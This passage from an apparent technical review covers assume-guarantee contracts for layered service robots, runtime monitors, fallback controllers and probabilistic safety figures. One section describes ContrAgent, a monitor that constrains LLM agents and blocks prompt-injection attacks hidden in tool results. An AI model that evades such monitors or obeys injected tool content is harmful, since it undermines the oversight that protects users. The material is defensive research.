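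The comparison also changes both the requirement and the mocks, because the derived requirement came with pessimistic mocks and the mission-only requirement with ideal ones. By definition, the 88 unsafe designs would all have failed a test that used pessimistic mocks and checked the robot's own contract, which is the test the plain-English condition had. For late and inaccurate reports, the experiment therefore shows that using the neighbours' bounds helps, but not that an engineer needs the quotient to use them. The stronger case for the quotient is that it lists the turning limits automatically, whereas the plain-English task included them only because the researchers added them.

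### Runs on the full simulator

The researchers then ran the chosen designs with the real perception, localisation and drive software. "Difficult runs" in this table refers to a setting that they searched for deliberately:

| Controller | Ordinary runs that met the robot's contract | Difficult runs that met it | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, derived requirement | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
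| Model's choice, plain English | 30 of 30 | not tested | 1.22 m |
| Model's first mission-only choice | 30 of 30 | not tested | 1.57 m |
| Unsafe mission-only choice | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Researchers' own controller | 30 of 30 | not tested | 1.56 m |
| Deliberate worst case | 0 of 30 | not tested | contact in 29 runs |

The first of the model's three choices is the unsafe one. It passed all 30 ordinary runs, but a design that fails several percent of the time could easily do that, and this one had failed only 8 of the 482 scenarios with pessimistic mocks.

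In the difficult setting, the position estimate was off by as much as localisation's contract allows, the worker appeared further away than they were, and they crossed at 0.6 metres per second. The unsafe design broke the 0.40-metre limit in 6 of 22 runs. In those six, every neighbour kept its guarantee and the worker stayed within the assumed limits. The robot also reached its dock each time, so a log of completed missions would not have revealed the violations. The researchers chose this setting to provoke violations, so 6 in 22 is not an estimate of how often they would happen in a warehouse.

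The design chosen under the derived requirement had only four difficult runs. A design that failed as often as the unsafe one would pass four independent runs about 28% of the time, so passing all four is weak evidence that the chosen design is safer. The robot's distance from the worker is better evidence, since it was never less than 1.4 metres.

The worst case in the bottom row is a controller that the researchers wrote to follow the mission-only requirement literally. It passed an early, 98-scenario version of the mission-only test. It shows how bad a design can be and still meet the requirement, but a competent engineer would probably not build it.

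A separate trial used a controller that broke a neighbour's assumption. It spun at 1.2 radians per second before the dock and then held still, although localisation guarantees an accurate position only after turns at 1.0 or less. The controller passed every scenario in the mission-only test but failed every scenario in the derived test. In all nine runs on the full simulator, the robot stopped 0.26 metres from the dock and reported a successful arrival. The researchers' own controller never triggered the fault in the same nine situations. A care robot with this fault could put a glass down just beyond the edge of a table and record the delivery as successful.

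### When a neighbour changes

An engineer who replaces a sensor can recalculate the requirement. Damera and colleagues tried this with the 288 governors on the menu that keep no memory of earlier observations, using the early set of 98 scenarios:

| Change to a neighbour | Safe designs | Met the quotient | Met the derived requirement | Met the mission-only requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
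| Reports up to 0.80 s old | 12 | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Reports at most 0.20 s old | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position at rest within 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The quotient admitted exactly the safe designs each time. The mission-only requirement admitted the same 120 designs every time because it doesn't depend on the neighbours' actual limits. It admitted them even in the bottom row, where the position error is twice the docking tolerance.

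The second row shows that the worst-case rule can reject safe designs. With reports up to 0.80 seconds old, the required distance at full speed grows from 1.64 to about 2.44 metres. None of the designs met the derived requirement, although 12 were safe. A less pessimistic calculation might accept some of the 12, and a faster sensor would restore the original margin, so the result doesn't show that the task is impossible.

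The method also worked for a different missing part. The researchers fixed the controller and asked the model to write the code that matches people in the camera image to points in the laser scan. This code now had to meet the controller's need for recent and accurate reports. The first run on the full simulator exposed a problem that the test hadn't covered, a laser scan that never arrived. The derived requirement hadn't made up for this gap in the test. After the researchers added the case to the test, the model rewrote its code, which then met both the derived requirement and the robot's own contract in all 30 runs.

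### Deciding which part is to blame

Suppose the robot touches the worker after 20 seconds, and 40 seconds later the worker starts running faster than the contract allows. The assumption is then false for the execution as a whole, so by the basic definition the controller has satisfied its contract vacuously, even though the contact happened before the worker broke the assumption.

In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport fixed this problem by requiring a guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than its assumption. Damera and colleagues use a slightly more lenient rule, which counts a failure against a part only if the part's assumption held at every step up to and including the one that settles the failure. Contact at 20 seconds therefore counts against the controller, whatever the worker does later. If the assumption and the guarantee fail at the same step, Abadi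 and Lamport would count a violation, while Damera and colleagues record the case separately.

When the robot comes too close to the worker, the evaluation program looks for the earliest broken condition among those behind the safety margin. In a tie, the worker's movement comes first, then perception, the drive and the controller. If the controller had already broken a neighbour's assumption, though, the neighbour's failure counts against the controller. These invented cases show the results:

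| What goes wrong before the robot comes too close | What the failure counts against |
|---|---|
| The worker lunges at 2 m/s | The surroundings, so no component |
| A report is 0.6 s old, although the robot is turning slowly | Perception |
| The robot turns at 1.2 rad/s with the worker in view, and perception then overstates the distance by 0.5 m | The controller |
| The controller lets the reported distance fall below the margin | The controller |

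When the robot misses a dock, the program always checks the surroundings first, then the drive, localisation and the controller, regardless of which problem occurred first. The exception for broken assumptions also applies here. In the nine false arrivals, localisation gave the wrong position after the controller had turned the robot too fast, so the fault is the controller's.

Blaming the earliest broken condition can give the wrong answer. If one report is slightly too old at 10 seconds but does no harm, and the controller then ignores a good report at 40 seconds, the rule still puts the blame on perception. *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality* instead bases blame on what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. With a fresh report at 10 seconds, the robot would still have come too close at 40, so the old report made no difference. This test is closer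 to how people usually think about blame, but it requires predicting how the rest of the run would have gone. The earliest broken condition can be read directly from a log, so it is useful for a first diagnosis, even if a serious accident calls for the other test as well.

### Applying the quotient to the three layers

The contract chain that Bensalem and colleagues propose runs only downward, but preservation obligations can run in any direction. If the operational layer's camera works only while the robot turns slowly, the functional layer needs a turning limit, which its published guarantee doesn't include. The quotient would add that limit automatically if it took the operational layer's full contract as an input.

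The user layer is harder to include. The warehouse contracts consist of distances, times and speeds, which the software can compare with numbers. The requirement "the plan does what the caregiver asked" has no formula yet, so an engineer can't calculate a quotient from it. The quotient also treats the neighbours' guarantees as certain, whereas Bensalem and colleagues let each one hold with some probability.

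Designers can use the idea behind the formula without doing the calculation. For each layer, they can ask what the other layers assume about it and add those assumptions to its specification. A language-model planner's prompt could include them too, for example that the robot carries glasses safely only on dry floors. The plain-English task in the warehouse study included a list of this kind, and the model made a safe choice with it, but this was a single choice with a strict test as a backstop.

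## What happens when an assumption fails

Contracts that fit together can still rest on false assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues point out that, under the basic definition of a contract, any violation of an assumption, however small, makes the guarantee vacuous. In practice, a robot usually keeps some of its protection, and how much depends on which assumption failed and whether any layer detected the failure.

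### Three failures in the care home

Suppose someone steals a caregiver's login and sends the robot to Room 12 with its camera on. On another day, Room 15's door sensor reports that the room is open during a clinical procedure. On a third day, a resident hurries down the corridor at 1.5 metres per second, although the distance barrier allows for only 0.5.

| False assumption | What lapses | What still works | Who could notice, and how | Signal |
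|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caregiver made the request | The robot goes only where the requester may send it | Rest hours, light checks, distance and force limits | User layer, if the staff rota shows that the caregiver has gone home | "Deny", and an alert to the manager |
| The door sensor is right | The robot stays within its ODD | The checks on the plan, and the distance to anyone the laser detects | Operational layer, if the camera shows staff around the bed | "Minimal risk condition", and a message to the caregiver |
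| Nobody approaches faster than 0.5 m/s | No collisions, and the limit on contact force | The checks on the plan and the surroundings, and the duty to correct or stop | Functional layer, from one laser scan to the next | "Override" |

The published contracts describe these failures badly. In the stolen login example, A_U is false. If the plan sends the robot somewhere the thief has no right to send it, A_O is false too, and the contract then requires nothing of the operational layer, even though its light sensor still works. A designer can avoid this by writing a separate contract for each guarantee, with only the assumptions that guarantee needs.

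In the other two cases, the layer's published assumptions are true, since they mention neither door sensors nor walking speeds. The wrong sensor reading therefore counts as a broken guarantee of the operational layer, and the collision as a broken guarantee of the functional layer. Both would count as failed assumptions only if the designer added the leftover assumptions to the contracts. The label determines whether the sensor's supplier or the layer's designer has to fix the problem.

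Every entry in the fourth column depends on further evidence. If the rota is out of date or the camera can't see the bed, all three layers report "nominal" and the log looks like that of a good run, as with the warehouse robot's false arrivals. An undetected failure doesn't trigger a fallback, so the designer has to rely on safety margins, a second source of information or later audits.

Detecting a failure takes time. Suppose the hurrying resident starts 1.5 metres away and the functional layer needs 0.2 seconds of scans to measure their speed. By then the resident is 1.14 metres away. To satisfy a barrier that allows for the true speed, the robot would have to back away immediately at 0.86 metres per second. A robot that can't move that fast has detected the failure too late to keep its distance, but it can still stop before the resident reaches it.

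### A monitor that separates the two kinds of failure

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor for software agents that act by calling tools, for example to issue a refund. Each contract has an assumption about things the agent doesn't control, such as tool results and permissions, and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. A language model drafts the contracts in temporal logic, and people review them. ContrAgent then compiles each assumption and each guarantee into its own automaton.

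A robot's skill calls could work the same way. One contract might assume that the permissions service keeps confirming the caregiver's login, and guarantee that the robot enters no room before checking its status. At every event, an ordinary program evaluates simple tests, such as whether the agent has called the skill "enter room", and advances both automata. The contract then has one of three verdicts:

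- IDLE: the assumption has failed permanently, so the agent owes nothing.
- FAIL: the guarantee has failed permanently and the assumption hasn't.
- ACTIVE: neither has failed permanently, although the agent may still have a duty to carry out.

For instance, if the robot must eventually confirm each delivery, the contract stays ACTIVE until the session ends and becomes FAIL only if no confirmation has arrived by then.

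During a run, ContrAgent blocks a call that would break a guarantee and gives the agent the reason, so it can try something else. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption. This works for software, but a robot's monitor can't prevent a resident from walking faster than the assumed limit.

The final verdict on a run can hide an earlier failure. Suppose the robot enters Room 15 unchecked at 13:00 and the permissions service goes down at 14:00. The verdict at 13:00 is FAIL, but the verdict for the whole run is IDLE, because the assumption didn't hold throughout. Abadi and Lamport's rule avoids this problem. An auditor should therefore read the verdicts step by step.

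Xiao and colleagues used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Result | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Enforce written procedures live in seven customer-service domains | Handled 98% of forbidden tasks safely, and the agent completed 90% of permitted ones | 0.135 s per task |
| AgentDojo | Block attacks hidden in tool results, in recorded runs | Successful attacks on GPT-4o fell from 47.7% to 11.1% | 0.16 ms per call |
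| R-Judge | Find unsafe behaviour in 571 records | Found 87% of unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct | None, since the runs were over |
| τ²-bench | Check 4,464 records against written policies | Claude 3.7 completed no task four times out of four without breaking a rule | None, since the runs were over |

On SOPBench, the agent alone (Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model) completed 91% of the permitted tasks but handled only 32% of the forbidden ones safely. A second language model acting as a guard raised the safe handling of forbidden tasks to 98%, the same as ContrAgent, but it let the agent complete only 24% of the permitted tasks and added 1.34 seconds. ContrAgent's main advantage over that guard is that it blocks little legitimate work.

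The other results are more mixed. ContrAgent detected about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest to rules their contracts didn't cover. On AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call. The τ²-bench result measures the agents' compliance rather than ContrAgent's accuracy, and it depends heavily on one rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. None of these figures measures how often an IDLE verdict was right.

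Xiao and colleagues didn't test ContrAgent on robots. In all three care-home failures, a monitor of this kind would probably have returned ACTIVE. The permissions service confirms the stolen login, the status check for Room 15 returns "open", and the resident's speed isn't part of any skill call. ContrAgent can distinguish a failed assumption from a broken guarantee only if the failure appears in the events it receives, and it treats those events as accurate.

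### Switching to a simpler controller

When a layer detects a problem, the robot needs a response that has been certified in advance. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) pairs an uncertified controller, which may be learned or bought from a supplier, with a slower certified one. A decision module chooses between them at fixed intervals of length Δ. If any possible command could take the robot out of its safe set within 2Δ, the module switches to the certified controller. The look-ahead is twice the interval so that the certified controller runs at least once before the robot can leave the set.

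The module returns control to the uncertified controller once the robot is in a smaller set of states, from which no command could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ. That controller then keeps control for at least one interval. The designer can shrink that set of states further, which reduces switching but leaves the slower controller in charge for longer. Nobody has to prove anything about the uncertified controller except which commands it can issue, so the design suits learned controllers well.

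Checking more often lets the robot use its faster controller for longer. If the robot and a resident can each move toward the other at 1 metre per second and the module checks every half second, the module has to switch controllers about a metre before the edge of the safe set. Checking every tenth of a second reduces this distance to 20 centimetres.

In one test, a drone flew a short course in 10 seconds with the uncertified controller, which could collide with obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the certified controller and 14 with SOTER. Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight. The certified controllers prevented 109 failures, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the module switched correctly but the operating system ran the certified controller too late. If the crashes are separate from the 109 prevented failures, as the description suggests, about one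 switch in four ended in a crash.

Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes, which is plausible. The crashes also show that a fallback needs its own contract. SOTER's proof assumes that the certified controller runs on time and that the estimate of the robot's state is accurate within known bounds. The drone's obstacles were also fixed and known in advance. SOTER would therefore not have helped with the door sensor in Room 15. It would have helped with the hurrying resident only if the designer's worst case included people moving that fast.

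Switching one part can also affect the others. If the functional layer switches to a slow controller, the plan may miss its deadline, and another layer may need to change mode too. Desai and colleagues leave such coordinated switching to future work.

### Certificates with several levels

A robot with only two controllers has few options when something goes wrong, but conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) provide more. *Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) describes a certificate with several levels of guarantee, each with its own conditions. Experts review the whole certificate in advance, and the machine then checks which conditions are true and selects the best level available.

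One example is a hay baler that steers the tractor pulling it. The main danger is that the tractor starts moving by itself while someone is standing nearby. At the top level, the safeguards against this meet a strict standard, and the baler can use all its automatic functions anywhere. At the middle level, the safeguards meet a lower standard, so full automation is allowed only in certain areas, for example away from houses. The default level requires no special conditions and allows neither automatic steering nor automatic starting from a standstill.

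A certificate for the care robot might look like this:

| Level | What the robot may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter rooms and hand over drinks | The door sensor and the room schedule agree, the camera works, and the brake passed today's test |
| 2 | Drive in corridors and leave drinks outside the door | The laser scanner works, and the brake passed today's test |
| Default | Stop and call for help | None |

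If the sensor reports that Room 15 is open but the schedule lists it as closed, the robot drops to level 2 and stays outside. It doesn't have to determine which source is wrong. The certificate resembles the autonomy envelope that Bensalem and colleagues propose, but it specifies exactly what evidence each level requires.

Schneider and colleagues give no test results. They also treat each piece of evidence as either true or false, so a light-level reading just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. They list uncertain evidence as an open problem.

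### A stop has assumptions too

The "None" in the last row can't be quite right, because even a stop works only under certain conditions. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, set these conditions out for GeoDiff, a planner that has to prove that a robot can drive through a tight space and stop inside its goal. The proof also covers emergency braking along the way. It rests on six assumptions, here with examples of how they might fail in the corridor:

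- The model covers the robot's full shape and its possible starting positions. (A tray sticks out.)
- Steering, delays and braking stay within stated limits. (The wheels are wet.)
- The map includes everything that takes up space until the evidence expires. (A resident comes out of a room.)
- Errors that the proof treats as shared really have the same source. (The robot's position and the map come from different scans.)
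- The checking program never underestimates the space the robot might need. (It rounds a number down.)
- Every movement and stop finishes within a known time, before the evidence expires. (The robot waits too long behind a trolley.)

Zheng and colleagues distinguish a safe abort, such as an emergency stop on the way to Room 12, from an arrival. An abort only has to be safe, while an arrival also has to leave the robot in the right place. They also don't assume that a stopped robot stays safe indefinitely. If its evidence is valid for ten seconds and it stops after eight, the certificate covers only two seconds of standing still. The robot therefore needs fresh checks for as long as it remains in a minimal risk condition.

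Certifying a stop is also much harder than finding a route. In 139 simulated tasks based on floor plans, the robot had to pass through a door, turn and stop within 5 centimetres of its goal. GeoDiff certified 61 of these tasks within 15 seconds, compared with 44 for a simpler version. An existing planner found routes for 119, but the researchers could turn only 13 of these into certified programs. The checker may have run out of time on the other routes, so they weren't necessarily unsafe. With a tolerance of 15 centimetres, GeoDiff certified 102 tasks, and a plain emergency stop doesn't need to hit a target.

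The certificate applies only if the robot does what the certificate describes. In a separate test, a tracking program followed routes taken from certificates but didn't carry out the certified programs in full. It had two collisions in 710 runs, both on the same task. Neither collision disproves the theorem, because the tracker didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. But a care home that bought a certified planner and connected it to an existing controller could easily make the same mistake.

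### When a small violation costs only a little

All these responses change what the robot does after a failure. Bensalem and colleagues also propose changing the contract, so that a small violation of the assumption causes at most a proportional loss of the guarantee. They don't give a formula, but one way to write such a robust contract is

dist(r, G) ≤ k × dist(r, A) whenever dist(r, A) ≤ ε

where dist(r, A) is how far a run r is from meeting the assumption and dist(r, G) is how far it is from meeting the guarantee. The number k is the price of a violation, and ε is the largest violation that the contract covers. If the assumption is true, both distances are zero and we're back to an ordinary contract.

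The distance barrier already behaves like this. Suppose the resident walks e metres per second faster than the filter allows for, and the robot always moves at the highest speed the filter permits. The distance d then changes at the rate

−α(d − d_min) − e

so it never falls below d_min − e/α. With α at 1 per second and d_min at 0.5 metres, an excess of 0.1 metres per second costs at most 10 centimetres, and the robot still keeps 40 centimetres away. Here k is 1 second and ε is just under 0.5 metres per second, because a larger excess uses up the whole distance. The robot also has to be able to back away as fast as the resident approaches.

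An ordinary contract that assumes people walk no faster than 0.5 treats an excess of 0.1 the same as an excess of 1.0. Even a filter that switched off as soon as anyone exceeded that speed would satisfy the contract.

### Where robust contracts come from

Computer scientists met this problem in reactive synthesis, where a program builds a controller from assumptions and guarantees. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, give an example in which two clients share a resource and are assumed never to request it at the same time. One correct controller responds to a single simultaneous request by never granting anything again. Their tool builds controllers in which finitely many violations of the assumption cause only finitely many violations of the guarantee. In the example, its controller ignores one of the two requests and then continues as normal.

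For ten clients, this robustness increased the circuit description from about 1,100 lines to 90,000 and the time to build it from less than a second to 58 minutes. This definition of robustness is also too weak for a care home, because a robot that hit three residents and then recovered would count as robust.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) argues that a small violation should lead to only a small loss. It reviews several ways to measure a violation, such as counting the time steps or the number of properties affected. It also describes k-resilience, which preserves every guarantee through up to k violations, provided the system then has long enough to recover. But counting time steps can give odd results, because a resident who walks slightly too fast for ten seconds would count as a worse violation than one who runs for a single second.

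The 2014 paper also warns about systems that make their own assumptions false. It compares them to a coach who promises to win unless a player gets injured, and then injures a player. Similarly, a functional layer could escape its contract by breaking its own speed limit. One remedy is to allow only assumptions that the surroundings can meet whatever the system does.

More recent work calculates how large a violation a system can tolerate. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) defines a part's resilience as the largest disturbance under which it still meets its requirement. For the barrier, if the requirement is to stay at least 0.3 metres away, the resilience is an excess speed of 0.2 metres per second. The method treats each part's effect on its neighbours as a disturbance. It uses one part's resilience to limit what the next part may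 do, and repeats this until the limits stop changing. For two parts, if the method finishes, it finds the largest tolerances of a certain simple shape.

This makes violations rarer, but the contract guarantees nothing once the disturbance exceeds the limit. The method also needs a numerical model of each part. The researchers applied it to small mathematical examples and a five-unit electrical grid.

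Another option is to revise the contract after a violation. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) weaken the assumption until it fits what happened, and then weaken the guarantees only as much as necessary. In one of their examples, the contract assumes that nobody ever locks a shared data bus, and then somebody does. An earlier method dropped this assumption completely, along with the rule against granting access while the bus is locked. Assuming instead that the bus always becomes available again eventually preserves every guarantee. In their case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees.

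In the care home, the assumption "the corridor is always lit" could become "the lights always come back eventually". The contract could still guarantee that the robot stays out of the dark and eventually reaches Room 12, but not that it gets there by 15:00. Any such revision comes after the first violation, so it can't protect whoever was in the corridor at the time.

### Measuring the distance between plans

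Robust contracts need a measure of distance, and nobody has found a suitable one for the meaning of a plan. "Bring water to Room 12" and "bring water to Room 15" differ by one character, but the second may send the robot into a clinical procedure. If a resident has trouble swallowing, leaving out the word "thickened" before "water" could make them choke. Yet "take the person in Room 12 something to drink" might lead to the same delivery as the first plan, even though the wording is very different.

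Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this obstacle and, for now, restrict their proposal to applications where a suitable distance exists. Existing methods can certify that a language model tolerates a certain number of changed words or characters, but that number measures the change in wording, not in meaning.

A designer could instead try to measure plans by their consequences, such as the number of visits during rest hours or the temperature of a drink. This would work for some rules, but a single distance for all plans seems unlikely because the consequences depend on the resident. Even plain water is dangerous to some people.

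Some assumptions either hold or fail completely, such as the assumptions that a login hasn't been stolen and that a room isn't closed for a clinical procedure. Of the three care-home failures, only the hurrying resident is a good case for a robust contract, because only that failure is a matter of degree.

### Two kinds of drift

An assumption may fail once by bad luck, but it can also fail increasingly often. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish environmental drift, where the surroundings become different from those the robot was certified for, from generative drift, where the language model starts to produce previously unseen kinds of plans. They treat both as violations of a layer's assumptions, so a robust contract could weaken its guarantee gradually in either case. The robot still needs a hard stop if it leaves its ODD altogether, and lasting drift of either kind calls for new certification.

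In the care home, environmental drift might mean darker corridors in winter or more residents with walking frames. The operational layer can track this by comparing its sensor readings with those from certification. Generative drift might mean that a planner that used to have the robot fetch one glass at a time starts having it leave a tray in the corridor between visits. Each action may be on the list of permitted skills, and the corridor itself is unchanged, so a monitor that compares sensor readings won't detect the drift. To detect it, someone has to compare the new plans with those used in testing.

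The remedies also differ, because a care home can keep the same version of the language model but can't keep its residents and furniture the same. Keeping the same version prevents sudden changes after an update, although the model may still write different plans for the same request.

The two kinds of drift are easy to confuse when the planner uses sensor data, because a moved table can lead to a new kind of plan. An engineer can separate them by storing each request with its scene description and the model version. The engineer can then run the new model on last year's scenes, where unfamiliar plans mean the model has changed, and last year's model on today's scenes, where they mean the home has changed.

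## Combining the layers' success rates into one figure

A care home considering buying the robot would like a single number, the chance that a plan runs safely from start to finish. Bensalem and colleagues count a run as safe only if all three guarantees, G_U, G_O and G_F, hold. For illustration, they suppose that the user layer meets its guarantee in 95% of runs, the operational layer in 90% and the functional layer in 92%. They combine these rates in four formulas, whose results range from 0.77 to 0.857 in the paper's 18 May 2026 version.

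### Layers in series

One failure is enough to make a run unsafe, so the layers work in series. If the user layer approves a visit to the wrong room, a perfect functional layer only ensures that the robot gets there without hitting anyone. If the layers fail independently of each other, the chance that none of them fails is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787

The result would be very different if the layers were spare barriers against the same hazard. An accident would then require all three to fail, which for independent layers has a probability of

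0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004

Anyone who mistakes layers in series for spares will therefore think failures are over 500 times rarer than they are.

The Swiss cheese model, which Shamsujjoha and colleagues used for software agents, treats layers as spares for one another. Google DeepMind's web page on its robots, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, uses the model too, with separate diagrams for semantic, physical and operational safety that each show several layers blocking a hazard. This is a sensible way to combine spares with layers in series, because the robot needs all three kinds of safety but a designer can add spares within each. Suppose the operational layer had two independent checks, each right 90% of the time, and failed only when both were wrong. Its success rate would rise to 0.99 and the product to 0.865. The gain would be much smaller if the checks were two light sensors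 with the same calibration error, because they would not be independent.

The three layers back each other up against some hazards. If the operational layer misses a dark corridor, the functional layer's laser scanner may still prevent a collision, but the formulas count the run as unsafe because G_O failed. A result of 0.787 therefore doesn't mean that someone gets hurt in 21% of runs.

### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

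An ordinary contract is either satisfied or not, so it has no place for a figure like 95%. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, added one by treating some of a component's inputs as random. A component M satisfies a contract with level β if

P(M ∩ {ω} ⊆ G) ≥ β

where ω is one history of the random inputs and G is the saturated guarantee. Take the brake that stops within 0.3 metres from any speed up to 0.6 metres per second, and suppose that it slides further on a wet floor. If the floor is wet in 2% of runs, the brake satisfies its contract with level 0.98. The planner's choice of speed has no probability attached, so on a dry floor the brake must stop in time from every permitted speed, not just from typical ones.

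Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, the pair satisfies the combined contract with level β₁ × β₂. The proof requires the two components to have separate random inputs, and neither may control an input that the other treats as random. The robot's three layers break both conditions because they all work on the same plan, and the plan that reaches the operational layer is the user layer's output. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the product of 0.787 for this robot.

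The level is a share of whole runs. Delahaye and Caillaud also considered measuring the share of time during which a component behaves well, but rejected this because the shares don't combine. Two parts can each behave well 90% of the time but both behave well at once only 80% of the time. The later *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) covers availability as well as reliability and reduces the checks to standard verification problems. Hampus and Nyberg's *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* allows continuous time and continuous states, which a theory needs to describe a moving robot, and applies its rules to automatic emergency braking.

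Li and colleagues instead put the probability inside the guarantee. Such a contract might require that, at each moment, the robot is at least 0.5 metres from people with a probability of at least 0.99. A component then either satisfies the contract or doesn't. But the probability applies to each moment separately, so if a run consisted of 60 independent moments, a robot that satisfied the contract could keep its distance throughout in only 55% of runs.

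Like Delahaye and Caillaud, Bensalem and colleagues attach the probability to the guarantee as a whole. They look for formulas that don't assume the layers succeed or fail independently, because the layers share a plan and perhaps a language model.

### The four formulas

Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the three success rates. A co-failure is a run in which two layers both fail their guarantees. The formulas are:

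- B1: P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2
- B2: P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + the sum of the three pairwise co-failure rates
- B3: P(safe) = 1 − P(at least one layer fails)
- B4: P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

In B4, p_O|U is the operational layer's success rate in runs where the user layer succeeded, and p_F|OU is the functional layer's success rate in runs where both the user and operational layers succeeded.

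In 1,000 runs, the user layer fails in 50, the operational layer in 100 and the functional layer in 80. These failures total 230, so at most 230 runs are unsafe and at least 770 are safe, which gives a B1 of 0.770. This bound is exact only if no two layers fail in the same run.

When layers do fail together, adding up their failures counts some runs more than once. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that each pair of layers fails together in 20 runs and that all three fail in 4 of them. The 1,000 runs then divide like this:

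| Layers that fail | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 826 |
| User layer only | 14 |
| Operational layer only | 64 |
| Functional layer only | 44 |
| Exactly two | 48 |
| All three | 4 |

The top row is B3, which equals 0.826. B4 follows the same runs through the layers in order and keeps only the successes at each layer. It relies on the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three events in any order.

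### The error in B2

With these numbers, B2 gives 0.770 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.830. This is higher than the exact value of 0.826, so B2 is not a valid lower bound.

The mistake concerns the runs in which all three layers fail. B1 counts such a run as three failures. B2 then subtracts one failure for each of the three pairs of layers that failed together, which leaves zero, so it counts the run as safe. The 4 runs in the bottom row account for the whole difference between 830 and 826. B2 is therefore an *upper* bound.

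Adding only two thirds of the co-failures gives a valid lower bound:

P(safe) ≥ 0.770 + ⅔ × 0.06 = 0.810

A run with three failures now counts as 3 − 2 = 1 failure, a run with two counts as 1⅓, and a run with one still counts as 1. No unsafe run counts as less than one failure, so the formula can't overstate safety. A designer could also add the co-failure rates of only two of the three pairs, which is valid for the same reason and requires less data. The bound is at least as good if those are the two largest rates.

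B2 can't be a valid lower bound at co-failure rates above 0.043, because it then exceeds 0.90, and the robot can't be safe more often than its weakest layer succeeds, which is 90% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues say that B2 remains valid up to a rate of 0.077, where it would reach 1, but a rate that high couldn't occur because the user layer fails in only 5% of runs.

### Two exact answers that differ

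The paper calls both B3 and B4 exact, yet B3 gives 0.826 and B4 gives

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

Both formulas are correct, but their inputs describe different robots. In the 1,000 runs above, the user layer succeeds 950 times. Of the operational layer's 100 failures, 20 coincide with user-layer failures and 80 occur in those 950 runs. So p_O|U is 870/950, or about 0.916. The functional layer fails in 44 of the remaining 870 runs, so p_F|OU is about 0.949. With these rates, B4 also gives 0.826.

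Bensalem and colleagues use 0.94 and 0.96 instead. If p_O|U is 0.94, the operational layer fails in 57 of the 950 runs where the user layer succeeded, so its other 43 failures must be among the 50 runs where the user layer failed. The two layers would then fail together at a rate of 0.043, not 0.02. The operational layer would fail 86% of the time after a user-layer failure and 6% of the time otherwise. The functional rate of 0.96 implies a similar pattern, with about 44 of that layer's 80 failures in the 107 runs where an upper layer had already failed.

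This mistake is easy to make when each figure looks plausible alone. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes it in agents made of several components, where each component's probabilities can be coherent but break the rules of probability when combined. The remedy here is to choose one set of inputs and calculate the other figures from it.

The results, from lowest to highest, are:

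| Formula | Result | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.770 | Lower bound from the three success rates |
| Simple product | 0.787 | Exact if the layers fail independently |
| B2, corrected | 0.810 | Lower bound if each pair co-fails in 2% of runs |
| B3 | 0.826 | Exact if, in addition, all three fail in 0.4% |
| B2, as published | 0.830 | Upper bound if each pair co-fails in 2% of runs |
| B4 | 0.857 | Exact for conditional rates of 0.94 and 0.96 |
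| Weakest layer | 0.900 | Upper bound from the three success rates |

The simple product can be lower than the corrected B2 because it is calculated as if the layers were independent. Independent layers would fail together less often, in 0.4% to 0.8% of runs, depending on the pair.

### Filtering and shared failures

Bensalem and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.787 to 0.857 to upstream filtering. The user layer blocks troublesome plans, such as visits during rest hours, and this leaves the lower layers with easier work. They add that each robot's data would have to show whether the benefit is real. For the operational layer, the claimed gain is

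p_O|U − p_O = (c − f_U × f_O) / p_U

where c is the co-failure rate of the user and operational layers, and f_U and f_O are their failure rates. The product f_U × f_O is 0.005, the rate at which independent layers would fail together. The gain is therefore positive exactly when the two layers fail together more often than chance would predict. With a co-failure rate of 0.043 it is 0.04, which is the whole step from 0.90 to 0.94.

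The "gain from filtering" and "correlated failure" are the same quantity, though the paper presents the first as a benefit and the second as a danger. The gain also doesn't measure the filter's effect. If the user layer never made a mistake, p_U would be 1 and p_O|U would equal p_O, so a perfect filter would show no gain. Its benefit would already be part of p_O, because the operational layer would receive only good plans. To measure that benefit, an engineer would have to compare the operational layer's failure rates with the user layer on and off, preferably in simulation.

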